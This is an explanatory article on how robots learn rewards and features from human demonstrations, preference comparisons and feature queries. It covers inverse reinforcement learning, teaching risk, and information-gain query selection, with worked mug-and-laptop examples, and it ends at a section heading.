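# How robots learn rewards and features by asking people targeted questions

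## Background: rewards, features and what a demonstration leaves open

Reward learning is a branch of robotics in which a robot infers how a person wants a task done and expresses it as a score, called the reward, that it can use to plan. Most of this work starts from demonstrations: a person performs the whole task, often by taking hold of the robot's arm and moving it, and the robot searches for a reward that would explain the motion. The robot can also show the person two motions and ask which is better, or ask whether a particular aspect of the task matters to them. Answering takes time, as demonstrating does, so much of the research is about which questions are worth asking.

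A robot arm carries a mug of coffee across a table, past an open laptop and a seated person. Similar scenes recur in the literature. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) used an arm that had to keep a cup away from a laptop. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) opens with a robot fetching coffee for a user who does not want it spilled on a laptop.

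### Trajectories, features and weights

A trajectory is the sequence of states the arm passes through. Each state is a list of raw numbers. In the experiments of Bobu and colleagues, it held 27 position coordinates for the joints and objects, plus the orientation of the gripper. People usually care about things like whether the mug is over the laptop, rather than the coordinates themselves, and a feature is a function that measures one such thing. The laptop feature in those experiments stays at zero while the gripper is more than 0.3 meters away horizontally and rises as it comes closer. Another feature measures how far the mug tips from upright.

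The usual reward is a weighted sum of features, added up along the trajectory:

$$R_\theta(\tau)=\sum_{s\in\tau}\theta^\top\phi(s)=\theta^\top\Phi(\tau)$$

Here φ(s) lists the feature values in state s, Φ(τ) lists their totals over the trajectory τ, and θ holds one weight per feature. If the features measure things the person dislikes, the weights are negative. The ratio of two weights shows how much of one feature the person would accept to avoid some of the other. With weights of −2 on closeness to the laptop and −1 on tilt, the person would accept two units of tilt to avoid one unit of closeness.

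With a reward of this form, the robot has only a handful of numbers to learn, but somebody has to supply the features, which together make up the robot's representation of the task. Sometimes that is easy. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) modeled the routes of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers with 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns, all of which they could get from a road database. Their predicted routes shared about 79 percent of their distance with the real ones, compared with 72 percent for a rule that picks the fastest route. There is no such database of what people mind in a kitchen. A neural network can instead learn a reward straight from the raw state and build its own features, but Bobu and colleagues point out that so many functions then fit the demonstrations that the robot needs a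 great deal of varied data to choose among them.

### From a demonstration back to a reward

Reinforcement learning looks for behavior that scores well under a given reward, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from observed behavior. The observed behavior is optimal under a large set of rewards. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every demonstration optimal. Ng and Russell (2000) call this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

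The standard response is to assume something about how people choose. Under the Boltzmann model, a person picks a trajectory with a probability that grows with its exponentiated reward:

$$P(\tau\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\beta R_\theta(\tau)}}{\sum_{\bar\tau}e^{\beta R_\theta(\bar\tau)}}$$

The sum runs over all the trajectories the person could have chosen (it becomes an integral when these are continuous). β measures how consistently the person follows the reward. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the best trajectory takes nearly all the probability. With a linear reward, β and θ enter only as a product, so we cannot tell from demonstrations alone whether a person cares a little and acts precisely or cares a lot and acts sloppily. Many methods fix β at 1.

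Ziebart and colleagues reach the same formula by another road. They look for a probability distribution over paths whose expected feature totals match those of the demonstrations. Many distributions do, so they take the one with maximum entropy, meaning the one that commits to nothing beyond the match. For linear rewards, when actions have predictable results, that distribution is the Boltzmann one with β at 1. Finding the weights is then a matter of climbing a gradient:

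$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\tilde{f}-\mathbb{E}_\theta[f]$$

The first term is the average feature total in the demonstrations, and the second is the average predicted from the current weights. If the predicted tilt is greater than the tilt the person showed, the weight on tilt goes down. The two terms are equal at the optimum, and a planner that matches the feature totals performs as well as the demonstrator did, whatever the true weights were. This guarantee covers only the situations in which the person gave the demonstrations.

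### One demonstration, several explanations

Suppose the arm can take four paths across the table, and the person demonstrates the first. The feature totals below are invented. The last three columns give each path's reward under three candidate explanations, with a weight of −1 on the features that matter under that explanation and 0 on the rest.

| Path | Closeness to laptop | Tilt | Only the laptop matters | Only tilt matters | Both matter |
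|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, level (demonstrated) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wide, tilted | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Over the laptop, level | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Over the laptop, tilted | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | −4 |

The demonstrated path is the best available in all three columns. With β at 1, the Boltzmann model gives it a probability of 0.44 if only the laptop matters, 0.44 if only tilt matters and 0.78 if both do. A robot that began with equal belief in the three would end at about 27, 27 and 47 percent. The demonstration therefore provides no evidence about whether the laptop or the tilt is the better single explanation. The gradient produces the same tie. With both weights starting at zero, the model's expected total is 1 on each feature and the person's total is 0 on each, so both weights decrease by the same amount.

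Repeating the same demonstration does not help, and can make the robot more confident in a wrong answer. If the person repeats that path ten times, the robot's belief that both features matter passes 99 percent, even if the person only cares about the laptop and holds cups level out of habit. The model does not account for habit. It assumes that someone indifferent to tilt would tilt the cup half the time, so every level cup counts as further evidence of a preference. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) makes the general point that the standard models in effect assume noisily optimal behavior and will be wrong about real people in most situations. People may also want a machine to behave differently than they do. Bıyık's Stanford thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), cites research suggesting that people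 prefer an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do.

The table leaves out the seated person because we assume all four paths pass them at the same distance. The closeness-to-person feature then adds the same constant to every reward, the constant cancels out of the Boltzmann formula, and the robot's belief about that feature's weight does not change. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) calls a feature underspecified when it matters but the demonstrations did not supervise it adequately. The paper says this can happen because the training situations do not cover the relevant cases, as here, or because the person neglects a feature when the arm is awkward to move or there is too much to attend to at once.

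The robot may also lack a feature that the person's motion depends on. It will then explain the motion with the features it does have. *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) describes this as a mismatch between the representation behind the person's input and the one the robot uses to interpret it, and warns that the robot may learn the wrong reward as a result.

This ambiguity doesn't matter while the robot stays at the same table. It matters when the robot has to trade one feature against another, say under a low shelf where the arm must either tip the cup or pass over the laptop. Rewards that explained the demonstration equally well now recommend opposite actions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behavior in one environment does not identify the reward. They also show, for a class of problems that includes an entropy term, that demonstrations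 of the same reward in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. It is unclear whether people would be willing to guide a robot's arm in enough different places to provide them.

### Asking instead of watching

The robot could instead construct the revealing case and ask about it. A preference query shows the person two trajectories and asks which they prefer. The usual model of the answer is the Bradley-Terry formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

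$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau_1)}}{e^{R_\theta(\tau_1)}+e^{R_\theta(\tau_2)}}$$

This is the Boltzmann model with β at 1 and two options, so only the difference between the two rewards matters. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model* describes a statistical extension in which the logarithm of each item's score is a weighted sum of measured variables, the same form as the linear reward.

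In the table example, suppose the robot asks the person to choose between the wide, tilted path and the level path over the laptop. If the person prefers the first, belief in "only tilt matters" falls from 27 to 6 percent and belief in "only the laptop matters" rises from 27 to 47. Had the robot instead compared the wide, level path with the tilted one over the laptop, the person would almost certainly have picked the first, and the three beliefs would have moved only from 27, 27 and 47 percent to 25, 25 and 50. Both questions have the same form and take the same effort to answer, but the robot would learn almost nothing from the second.

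The robot could also have asked directly whether tilt matters. This is a feature query, a question about a named feature, and an honest "no" would leave only the laptop explanation. The query works only if the robot already has a tilt feature and the person understands the question and can report what they care about.

*Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu and Peng, 2022) distinguishes task-specific input from representation-specific input. Demonstrations and preference queries are task-specific. They are meant to convey the whole reward, and any features the robot learns from them are a by-product. Representation-specific input is meant to convey the features themselves. It includes feature queries; label queries, which show a state and ask whether or how strongly a concept holds in it; feature traces, in which the person moves the arm so that one feature steadily decreases;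 and similarity queries, which ask which two of three trajectories are most alike.

The other decision is how to choose each question. The person can choose it by deciding what to demonstrate, or the robot can draw two trajectories at random. In active selection, the robot chooses the question whose answer should teach it most, often measured by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward. Bıyık argues that comparisons need active selection because each one provides so little information. A choice between two options yields at most one bit, while a demonstration shows an action at every time step.

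A reported gain can come from the kind of input the robot asks for or from how it selects its questions. Bobu and colleagues compared feature traces with demonstrations and let the person choose where each trace began, so any advantage comes from the kind of input rather than from the robot's selection. Merker and colleagues asked for demonstrations in every condition and compared targeted requests with random ones and with passive collection. This mostly tests selection, although the targeted requests also came with an explanation of what the robot was unsure about, which may account for part of any gain. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) keeps the preference query and changes which pairs the robot shows, steering them toward underspecified features. A study that tested actively chosen comparisons against ordinary demonstrations would change both the input and the selection, so its result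 could not be attributed to either one.

### Measuring what the robot learned

To measure the error in a learned reward, researchers need to know the correct one. They often use a simulated human, a program that answers the robot's questions according to a reward the researchers specified. With real participants, they can assign each person a preference and ask them to teach it to the robot.

Even then the two rewards are not directly comparable, because doubling every weight or adding a constant changes the reward values without changing the best behavior. Bobu and colleagues therefore rescale each reward to run from 0 to 1 over 10,000 sampled states before computing the mean squared error. When the robot and the simulated human share features, a simpler check is the cosine of the angle between the true and learned weight vectors, which ignores scale.

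The second measure is behavior. The robot plans under the learned reward, and the researchers score the plan under the true one. Bobu and colleagues tested 100 pairs of start and goal positions and divided each plan's score by that of the best plan. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* uses a scale from 0 for the worst possible trajectory to 1 for the best. The two measures can disagree. A robot that wrongly believes tilt matters as much as the laptop has the wrong weights, yet in the table example above it still takes the wide, level path and gets a perfect score. Only a test scene that forces a trade-off, like the low shelf, would reveal the error, so how informative a behavior score is depends on the scenes tested. Bobu and colleagues add a third check, the probability that the learned reward assigns to trajectories that are optimal under the true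 one.

Researchers usually plot one of these measures against the number of answers, and a method looks efficient if its curve rises early. But the number of answers doesn't measure effort, because ten demonstrations, ten comparisons and ten feature traces take different amounts of work. In Bobu and colleagues' experiments, a demonstration averaged 61 states and a trace 31. Exact numerical values of a feature are also easy to count as answers, but Bobu and Peng warn that such labels are burdensome to give and imprecise.

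Effort varies even within one kind of question. Bıyık compared two rules for selecting preference queries, volume removal and information gain. Volume removal tended to produce pairs that were almost equally good or equally bad, and participants rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier. Researchers have to measure this effort by asking people. Bobu and colleagues used a seven-point survey covering mental and physical effort, time and stress, partly modeled on NASA's workload questionnaire. Reported effort does not always fall when learning improves. When Bıyık had people train a robot with demonstrations followed by comparisons, they rated the result significantly better than a robot trained on demonstrations alone and preferred that way of training it, but he found no evidence that they thought it was easier.

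## The first questions about features, 2006 to 2018

Researchers first asked people about features in text classification. A text classifier sorts documents, for example into stories about Hurricane Mitch and everything else, and its features are words and short phrases. These features already have names, so a person can look at the word "Mitch" and say whether it will help sort the documents. In the robot methods that followed, up to 2018, the learner similarly starts with a list of features and some way of referring to each one, and the person says which of them matter.

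### Asking which words matter

In ordinary active learning, the classifier picks a document it is unsure about, a person says which category it belongs to, and the classifier retrains. Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006), in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, added a question about words to each round. Their classifier gives every word a weight and decides by the weighted sum, much as a linear reward does. After two starting documents, one from each category, a round goes like this:

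1. The classifier picks the document it is least certain about from a random sample of 500, and the person labels it.
2. The program ranks words by how well they separate the two categories in the documents seen so far, and shows the top ten that the person has not already marked.
3. The person marks the relevant ones.
4. The program multiplies the count of every marked word by ten and retrains the classifier.

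Multiplying the counts of marked words works because training penalizes large weights, and a word with a larger count can have the same effect with a smaller weight. The classifier therefore relies more on the marked words. In a small example with two documents and two words, it relies on both words equally until the person marks one. The marked word then gets ten times the weight of the other.

Like the mug demonstration, a handful of labeled documents provides little evidence about which features matter, and one of the classifiers had 33,378 features.

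Raghavan and colleagues tested whether people could answer the word questions by having eight participants judge words, one at a time, for five classification problems. The correct answers were the 20 words that best separated the categories across the whole labeled collection. Participants found 65 percent of these words. The classifier's ranking contained 38 percent after 50 labeled documents. People needed an average of 2.8 seconds to judge a word and 14.3 seconds to label a document. One participant kept confusing news about earnings with news about acquisitions, but still picked useful words for the earnings category. Another rejected "ct" because she didn't realize it stood for "cents" until she read the documents.

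The researchers then replayed these stored judgments in simulated training runs. They scored the classifier by F1, which combines the share of relevant documents it finds with the share of documents it selects that are relevant, on a scale from 0 to 1. With seven labeled documents, the word questions raised F1 from 0.04 to 0.60 on the Hurricane Mitch task and from 0.49 to 0.60 on telling baseball from hockey.

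But these comparisons hold the number of documents fixed, and judging ten words takes about twice as long as judging one document. At the average speeds above, seven documents plus the word questions would take about four minutes, and 22 documents without the word questions would take a little over five. On Hurricane Mitch, the word questions still lead to a much higher score, 0.60 against 0.08. On the other four problems, the 22 documents lead to somewhat higher scores. The word questions clearly reduced the number of documents needed, but it is less clear how often they saved time.

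*Active Learning by Labeling Features* (Druck, Settles and McCallum, 2009) dealt with this by counting the effort of each action in seconds. It also replaced questions about whole texts with questions about single words. The program had to divide apartment ads into 11 fields, such as rent and contact details, and research references into 13, such as author and book title. The person saw a word and either named the field it indicates ("call" indicates contact details) or skipped it. Training then adjusted the model so that it labeled most occurrences of "call" in the unlabeled ads as contact details. If the person named two fields for a word, the target was half each.

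Choosing questions by information gain would have been ideal, but it was too slow because it required retraining the model for every possible answer to every possible question. The program instead used a shortcut called weighted uncertainty, which multiplies the model's average uncertainty at the places where a word appears by the logarithm of the word's count. This favors common words in passages where the model is still uncertain.

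Druck and colleagues estimated from watching people work that it takes four seconds to label a feature, two seconds to skip one, and 0.7 seconds to label a word of running text. The table gives the percentage of words the model assigned to the correct field after ten simulated minutes.

| What the simulated person labeled | How the program chose it | Apartment ads | References |
|---|---|---|---|
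| Whole texts | At random | 53.6 | 81.1 |
| Whole texts | Most uncertain | 57.9 | 83.2 |
| Features | At random | 64.8 | 83.7 |
| Features | Most frequent | 71.6 | 79.8 |
| Features | Weighted uncertainty | 74.6 | 88.1 |

This is one of the few early experiments in which we can separate the effect of the kind of question from the effect of how the questions were chosen. When texts and features were both chosen at random, asking about features instead of texts gained 11 points on the ads and about 3 on the references. Choosing the features by weighted uncertainty instead of at random gained another 10 points on the ads and 4 on the references. On the ads, just asking about the most frequent features gave most of that second gain.

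The comparison between texts and features is complicated because the training method changed along with the type of question. When the researchers used feature answers with a different training method, still choosing questions by weighted uncertainty, accuracy was 60.8 percent on the ads and 66.2 percent on the references. The second figure is far below what labeled texts achieved, so the value of a feature answer depends on the training method.

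Three real people also tried the system, labeling for ten minutes with each method, and all three got better results from features. They had to wait several minutes between rounds while the model retrained. *Closing the Loop* (Settles, 2011) later described an annotation system that queries users about both words and documents and retrains fast enough for interactive use.

### What people ask when they learn a task

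It is harder to ask about a robot's features. Few people have an opinion about the rotation of a gripper around its x-axis, at least under that description. There was already some evidence that people like a robot to ask questions: Cakmak et al. (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, found that participants considered a robot more intelligent and easier to teach when it did. Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, looked at which questions it should ask. They distinguished three:

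- In a label query, the robot performs a motion and asks whether it did the task correctly. (The label queries described earlier ask about a single concept instead.)
- In a demonstration query, the robot sets up a situation, for example by holding the salt high above the bowl, and asks the person to demonstrate from there.
- In a feature query, the robot asks about one aspect of the task, such as whether the bottle has to start at a certain angle.

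Each type of query has a weakness. If the answer to a label query is no, the robot doesn't know which part of the motion was wrong. A demonstration query lets the robot choose only where the motion starts, and the person still has to demonstrate the whole motion. A feature query works only if the person can recognize the feature.

In the first experiment, twelve people took the robot's place and learned four tasks, which used colored blocks and circles to represent activities such as making a sandwich or salting food. For each task, they watched two recorded demonstrations, asked the experimenter at least three questions, and then did the task themselves from two new starting arrangements. They asked an average of 41 questions each in a session of about 25 minutes. Of these questions, 82 percent were feature queries, 14 percent were label queries and 4 percent were demonstration queries.

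The category was broad, which explains some of that majority. It included any general question about an aspect of the task: whether a feature matters (28 percent of the feature queries), whether it must have a certain value (35 percent), whether it may have a certain value (27 percent) and what values it can have (10 percent). Participants could also replay the videos whenever they liked, so they had less reason to ask for another demonstration.

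People often avoided naming the feature. In 59 percent of feature queries, they pointed, gestured or acted out the value they meant. One participant gripped a block in several ways while asking whether the grip mattered. A robot can do this too, which partly solves the problem of technical feature names, but it can only act out features already on its list.

In the second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot named Simon to pour cereal, add salt and pour soda. They gave two demonstrations of each skill by moving its arm, and Simon then asked two scripted questions. The questions were always label queries for the cereal, demonstration queries for the salt and feature queries for the soda. At the end, participants ranked the question types.

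| | Label | Demonstration | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked smartest (of 18 people) | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Ranked most informative | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Ranked easiest to answer | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Seconds for the robot to ask | 14.1 | 7.4 | 9.6 |
| Seconds for the person to answer | 3.3 | 24.1 | 7.2 |

Only the ranking for smartness was statistically significant. Including the time to ask and the time to answer, label and feature queries each took about 17 seconds and demonstration queries took 31. The average for feature queries includes several people who didn't understand the question and needed the experimenter to repeat it. Without them, people took an average of 4.1 seconds to answer a feature query.

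Participants also complained that yes or no wasn't always enough. One said that whether Simon could pour from different heights "depended", so answering yes to such a question would give the robot false information.

These results show that people find feature queries natural and quick to answer. Cakmak and Thomaz did not train a learner on the answers, so we can't conclude that a robot learns more from them. Each type of question was also paired with a different skill, so some of the difference in ratings could come from the skills, such as those involving cereal and soda, rather than the questions. Cakmak and Thomaz recommended that robots rely mainly on feature queries, but warned that these are the hardest to generate automatically in a form people can understand.

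Letting the person choose from the whole list can make that easier. In *An HRI Approach to Feature Selection*, Bullard, Chernova and Thomaz proposed letting users directly select the features that a robot should use to classify the objects in a task. They developed the idea in *Human-Driven Feature Selection for a Robotic Agent Learning Classification Tasks from Demonstration* (2018), using the example of a robot that sorts groceries and asks a person which features best distinguish the classes of objects. These questions are similar to the 2006 questions about words, but they concern measured properties of objects. The person's answer determines which inputs the classifier uses, so it comes before any question about how much each input should count.

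### Asking why, after each comparison

A robot that learns a reward is trying to learn the weights on its features. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) extended the preference query by also asking, after each comparison, which feature was most responsible for the person's choice. They tried this on driving styles, with seven features that included speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane.

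The robot keeps a belief b(θ), a probability for each candidate set of weights. The person's answer to a query q now has two parts, the preferred trajectory c and the responsible feature f, and the robot multiplies its belief by the probability of each:

$$b'(\theta)\propto b(\theta)\,P(c\mid\theta,q)\,P(f\mid\theta,q)$$

The first probability is the Bradley-Terry formula with a consistency parameter β for comparisons. The second is

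$$P(f\mid\theta,q)=\frac{\exp\left(\beta^f\,\theta_f\,|\Delta\Phi_f|\right)}{\sum_i \exp\left(\beta^f\,\theta_i\,|\Delta\Phi_i|\right)}$$

Here ΔΦ_f is the difference between the two trajectories' totals for feature f, and β^f measures how reliably people name the right feature. A person is likely to name a feature if it has a large weight and the trajectories differ a lot on it. The formula suits features that people want more of, but the weights in the mug example are negative, so we have to use their absolute values.

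In the mug example, comparing the wide, level path with the tilted path over the laptop left the robot's beliefs at 25 percent for "only the laptop matters", 25 for "only tilt matters" and 50 for "both matter". Suppose the robot then asks the reason for the person's choice, and the person says it was the laptop. With β^f at 1, that answer has a probability of 0.88 if only the laptop matters, 0.12 if only tilt does and 0.5 if both do. The beliefs move to 44, 6 and 50 percent. The feature answer separates the laptop from the tilt, which the comparison could not do because the paths differed in both.

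The model treats the two answers as independent once the weights are fixed, so a person who picks the wrong trajectory can still give the robot useful information by naming the right feature.

The robot chose its queries by volume removal, which here meant picking the query whose two answers were together expected to remove the most probability from candidate weights. In simulations with 20 different true rewards and up to 40 queries, adding the feature question gave more accurate weights and better driving than comparisons alone, with both perfect and noisy answers. The noise levels came from a pilot with a few real people. Unexpectedly, their comparisons were much more consistent when they also had to name a feature (the estimated β was 5.65, against 1.6 for comparisons alone). Thinking about the reason may help people compare. Basu and colleagues suggest another explanation, that their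 algorithm picks pairs that differ in only a few features, which makes them easier to judge.

They also let simulated people answer "I don't know" to the feature question, which improved learning. But when they built the same behavior into the rule for selecting queries, learning fell to about the level of comparisons alone. They had expected a more accurate model of the person to help, and suspected that it interacted badly with volume removal.

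Ten students then answered 20 queries of each type. Across ten new traffic scenes, 74 percent of their choices were for the car trained with feature questions. They rated the feature questions as useful (5.8 out of 7) and said they would answer them even if it took extra work.

Adding a feature question to each of twenty queries produces up to 40 answers, and the study did not compare the methods at equal time or effort. Its result supports asking why after a comparison, if the person is willing to answer, but doesn't show whether more comparisons would have been a better use of the same time. The study also included no demonstrations, so it doesn't show that these queries work better than demonstrating. The authors acknowledge that the questions only work if the features can be explained to the person answering. Systems from 2023 onward collect preferences about individual features in freer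 language.

### When the teacher and the learner see different features

The work described so far assumes that the robot and the person share a list of features, and the only question is which of them matter. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, worked out what can go wrong when they don't share one. The true reward is a weighted sum of features φ(s), with a weight vector w\* scaled to length 1. The learner sees only Aφ(s), where A is a matrix that Haug et al. call its worldview. In the simplest case, A drops some of the features.

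Some changes in the true features are invisible to such a learner. If A drops tilt, the mug can tip without anything changing in the robot's view. The teaching risk measures how much the reward can depend on changes like that:

$$\rho(A;w^*)=\max_{Av=0,\ \|v\|\le 1}\langle w^*,v\rangle$$

The teaching risk is the largest effect on the true reward of any change v that the learner cannot see and that has at most unit length. If a person's weights are −2 on closeness to the laptop and −1 on tilt, they become −0.89 and −0.45 when scaled to length 1. A robot that lacks the tilt feature then has a teaching risk of 0.45, and one that lacks the laptop feature has a risk of 0.89. A robot that sees only a single number, twice the closeness plus the tilt, can't tell the two features apart, but its risk is zero because the true reward depends only on that number.

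The bound compares the teacher's behavior with the learner's. Let μ be the average feature totals that a way of behaving produces (with later steps counting for less), and suppose the learner has matched the teacher's totals to within ε in the features it can see. Then the difference in true reward satisfies

$$|R(\pi^T)-R(\pi^L)|<\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma(A)}+\rho(A;w^*)\cdot D$$

π^T and π^L are the teacher's and the learner's policies, their rules for choosing actions. D is the largest distance between the feature totals of any two policies. σ(A) is the least that A stretches any direction the learner can see, and equals 1 when A simply drops features.

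More demonstrations can reduce only the first term, because they give the learner a better estimate of the totals it can see, so ε shrinks. The second term depends on which features the learner has and what the person wants, and demonstrations change neither. In the mug example, the person demonstrates the wide, level path, and the robot without a tilt feature records zero closeness to the laptop. The wide, tilted path also has zero closeness, so the robot can take it, match the demonstration exactly on the features it has, and lose 0.89 of true reward (two units of tilt at about 0.45 each). The robot still couldn't distinguish the two paths after a hundred more demonstrations of the level one.

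Choosing the demonstrations cleverly doesn't help much. Haug and colleagues give the example of a row of five cells whose rewards rise from left to right, and a learner that can only tell whether it is in the middle cell. The best policy heads for the right end, which looks the same to the learner as heading for the left end. A teacher can limit the damage by demonstrating a mediocre policy, which goes to the middle cell and then moves back and forth between it and the cell to its right. The learner may still copy the mirror image, but that is less bad than heading for the left end. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that demonstrations in different enough environments can settle an ambiguous reward, but their result assumes that the learner can represent the true reward, which this learner can't. Under a technical assumption about the set of possible behaviors, Haug and colleagues prove that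 whenever the teaching risk is above zero, the behavior that is best under the true reward is suboptimal under every reward the learner can express.

Their remedy is to teach features as well as behavior. In each round, the teacher gives the learner the feature that most reduces the teaching risk, and the learner trains on the demonstrations again. In simulated grid worlds with 100 true features, 70 of which the teacher could offer, this worked consistently better than adding features at random. It did slightly worse than trying every feature in a simulated training run and keeping the best, a method that is much slower and requires the teacher to know how the learner learns. The experiments also showed that the bound is pessimistic, since learners often did well even at a fairly high teaching risk.

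No people took part, and the learner never asks questions. The teacher chooses the features, which requires knowing both the true weights and the learner's worldview. A robot couldn't use teaching risk to pick its own questions, because calculating it requires the weights the robot is trying to learn. A person teaching a robot knows roughly what they want, but not which features the robot is missing.

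The teacher in this scheme also picks features from a fixed list. Haug and colleagues need that restriction because otherwise the teacher could supply the true reward as a single new feature and finish in one step. The scheme therefore cannot supply a feature that nobody has listed or named. Bobu and colleagues' feature traces are meant for that case.

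## Choosing the most informative question, 2009 to 2026

A robot that already has the right features can still waste most of its questions. In the mug example, two comparisons took the person the same effort, but one changed the robot's beliefs a lot and the other barely changed them. From 2009 onward, researchers developed rules that let a robot estimate how useful a question will be before asking it.

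Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this for demonstrations. Their robot considers the rewards that fit the demonstrations so far and works out the best actions in each state for each reward. It then requests a demonstration in the state where it is most uncertain what to do. In the mug example, all three explanations are consistent with taking the wide, level path across the open table but imply different actions under the low shelf, so the robot would ask for a demonstration there.

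The person still has to demonstrate, and someone has to get the arm to the shelf. With a comparison, the robot can show two motions in simulation and the person only has to pick one. But a comparison conveys much less than a demonstration, so it matters more which comparison the robot chooses.

### Volume removal

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues had the robot construct pairs of trajectories using a rule called volume removal. The robot's belief is a total volume of 1, spread over the candidate weights. When the person answers, the robot multiplies each candidate's share by the probability that someone with those weights would have given that answer. If that probability is 0.9, the candidate keeps 90 percent of its share. The volume removed is the total share lost across all candidates, before the robot rescales the shares to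 add up to 1.

The robot doesn't know which answer it will get, so it picks the pair for which even the less useful answer removes a lot. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, write the rule as

$$\max_{\tau_1,\tau_2}\ \min\left\{\mathbb{E}_\theta[1-P(\tau_1\mid\theta)],\ \mathbb{E}_\theta[1-P(\tau_2\mid\theta)]\right\}$$

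The two expectations add up to 1, so a pair can score at most 0.5, which happens when the robot thinks both answers are equally likely. That seems sensible, since the robot learns little from an answer it could have predicted. In the mug example, comparing the wide, tilted path with the level path over the laptop scores 0.50, while comparing the wide, level path with the tilted path over the laptop scores 0.07.

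But the robot may also be unable to predict the answer because the options are too similar. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, prove that two identical trajectories always get the highest score under volume removal. The person picks one at random, so every candidate loses half its share, and rescaling leaves the belief unchanged. Nearly identical trajectories have almost the same problem. If the robot is learning how fast to move and considers every speed from 0 to 10 meters per second equally likely, volume removal leads it to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 meters per second.

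Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in earlier studies. Bıyık and colleagues explain that the pair with the highest score is hard to find, so the search usually stops at a pair that only scores higher than similar pairs. That pair can be more informative than the highest-scoring one.

### Information gain

Their alternative was to measure how much the robot's uncertainty falls after rescaling. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H, which is 1 bit for two equally likely possibilities and 0 when the answer is certain. The information gain of a query Q with answer q is the entropy of the belief now, minus the entropy the robot expects it to have after the answer:

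$$I(\theta;q\mid Q)=H(\theta)-\mathbb{E}_q\left[H(\theta\mid q,Q)\right]$$

It is easier to calculate this from the answers than from the weights. By Bayes' rule, an answer changes the probability of each candidate by the factor

$$\frac{P(\theta\mid q,Q)}{P(\theta)}=\frac{P(q\mid\theta,Q)}{P(q\mid Q)}$$

The information gain is the average logarithm of the left side, over all candidates and answers. Averaging the logarithm of the right side instead gives

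$$I(\theta;q\mid Q)=H(q\mid Q)-\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[H(q\mid\theta,Q)\right]$$

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's weights, which reflects how close the choice is for the person. A good question therefore has an answer that is hard for the robot to predict but easy for the person to give. Volume removal considers only how hard the answer is to predict. For two identical trajectories, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero, the lowest possible value.

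Take a robot that considers just two weight vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), equally likely. The first means that the person cares only about feature one, and the second that they care only about feature two. Suppose the feature totals of two trajectories differ by (2, −2), so that the first trajectory has two more units of feature one and two fewer of feature two. Someone with weights (1, 0) prefers the first trajectory by 2 units of reward, and under the Bradley-Terry formula picks it with a probability of 0.88. Someone with weights (0, 1) picks it with a probability of 0.12. The robot's own prediction is the average, 0.5, so its uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. If it knew the weights, the remaining uncertainty would be

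$$-0.88\log_2 0.88-0.12\log_2 0.12\approx 0.53$$

The information gain is therefore about 0.47 bits. Calculating it from the beliefs gives the same figure, because either answer moves them from 50 and 50 percent to 88 and 12 percent, which reduces their entropy from 1 bit to 0.53 bits.

If the totals differ by (2, 2) instead, both kinds of person prefer the first trajectory by 2 units and pick it with probability 0.88. The robot's uncertainty about the answer is 0.53 bits, but all of it comes from noise in the person's choice, so the gain is zero. The table shows other pairs.

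| Difference in feature totals | Chance of picking the first, weights (1, 0) | Chance of picking the first, weights (0, 1) | Volume removal score | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, −6) | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| (2, −2) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| (0.2, −0.2) | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 |

Volume removal scores the top four pairs equally, while information gain ranks them by how clear the contrast is. The information gains for the two comparisons in the mug example are 0.25 and 0.03 bits.

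With more realistic beliefs, the robot draws M candidates from its belief and estimates the gain as

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{q\in Q}\sum_{\theta}P(q\mid Q,\theta)\,\log_2\frac{M\,P(q\mid Q,\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}P(q\mid Q,\theta')}$$

This takes about as much computation as volume removal. But it relies on a model of the person in which a choice is easy if the rewards are far apart. The model ignores other difficulties, such as having to watch two long motions that differ in many ways. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of this model limits their approach.

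### One question at a time

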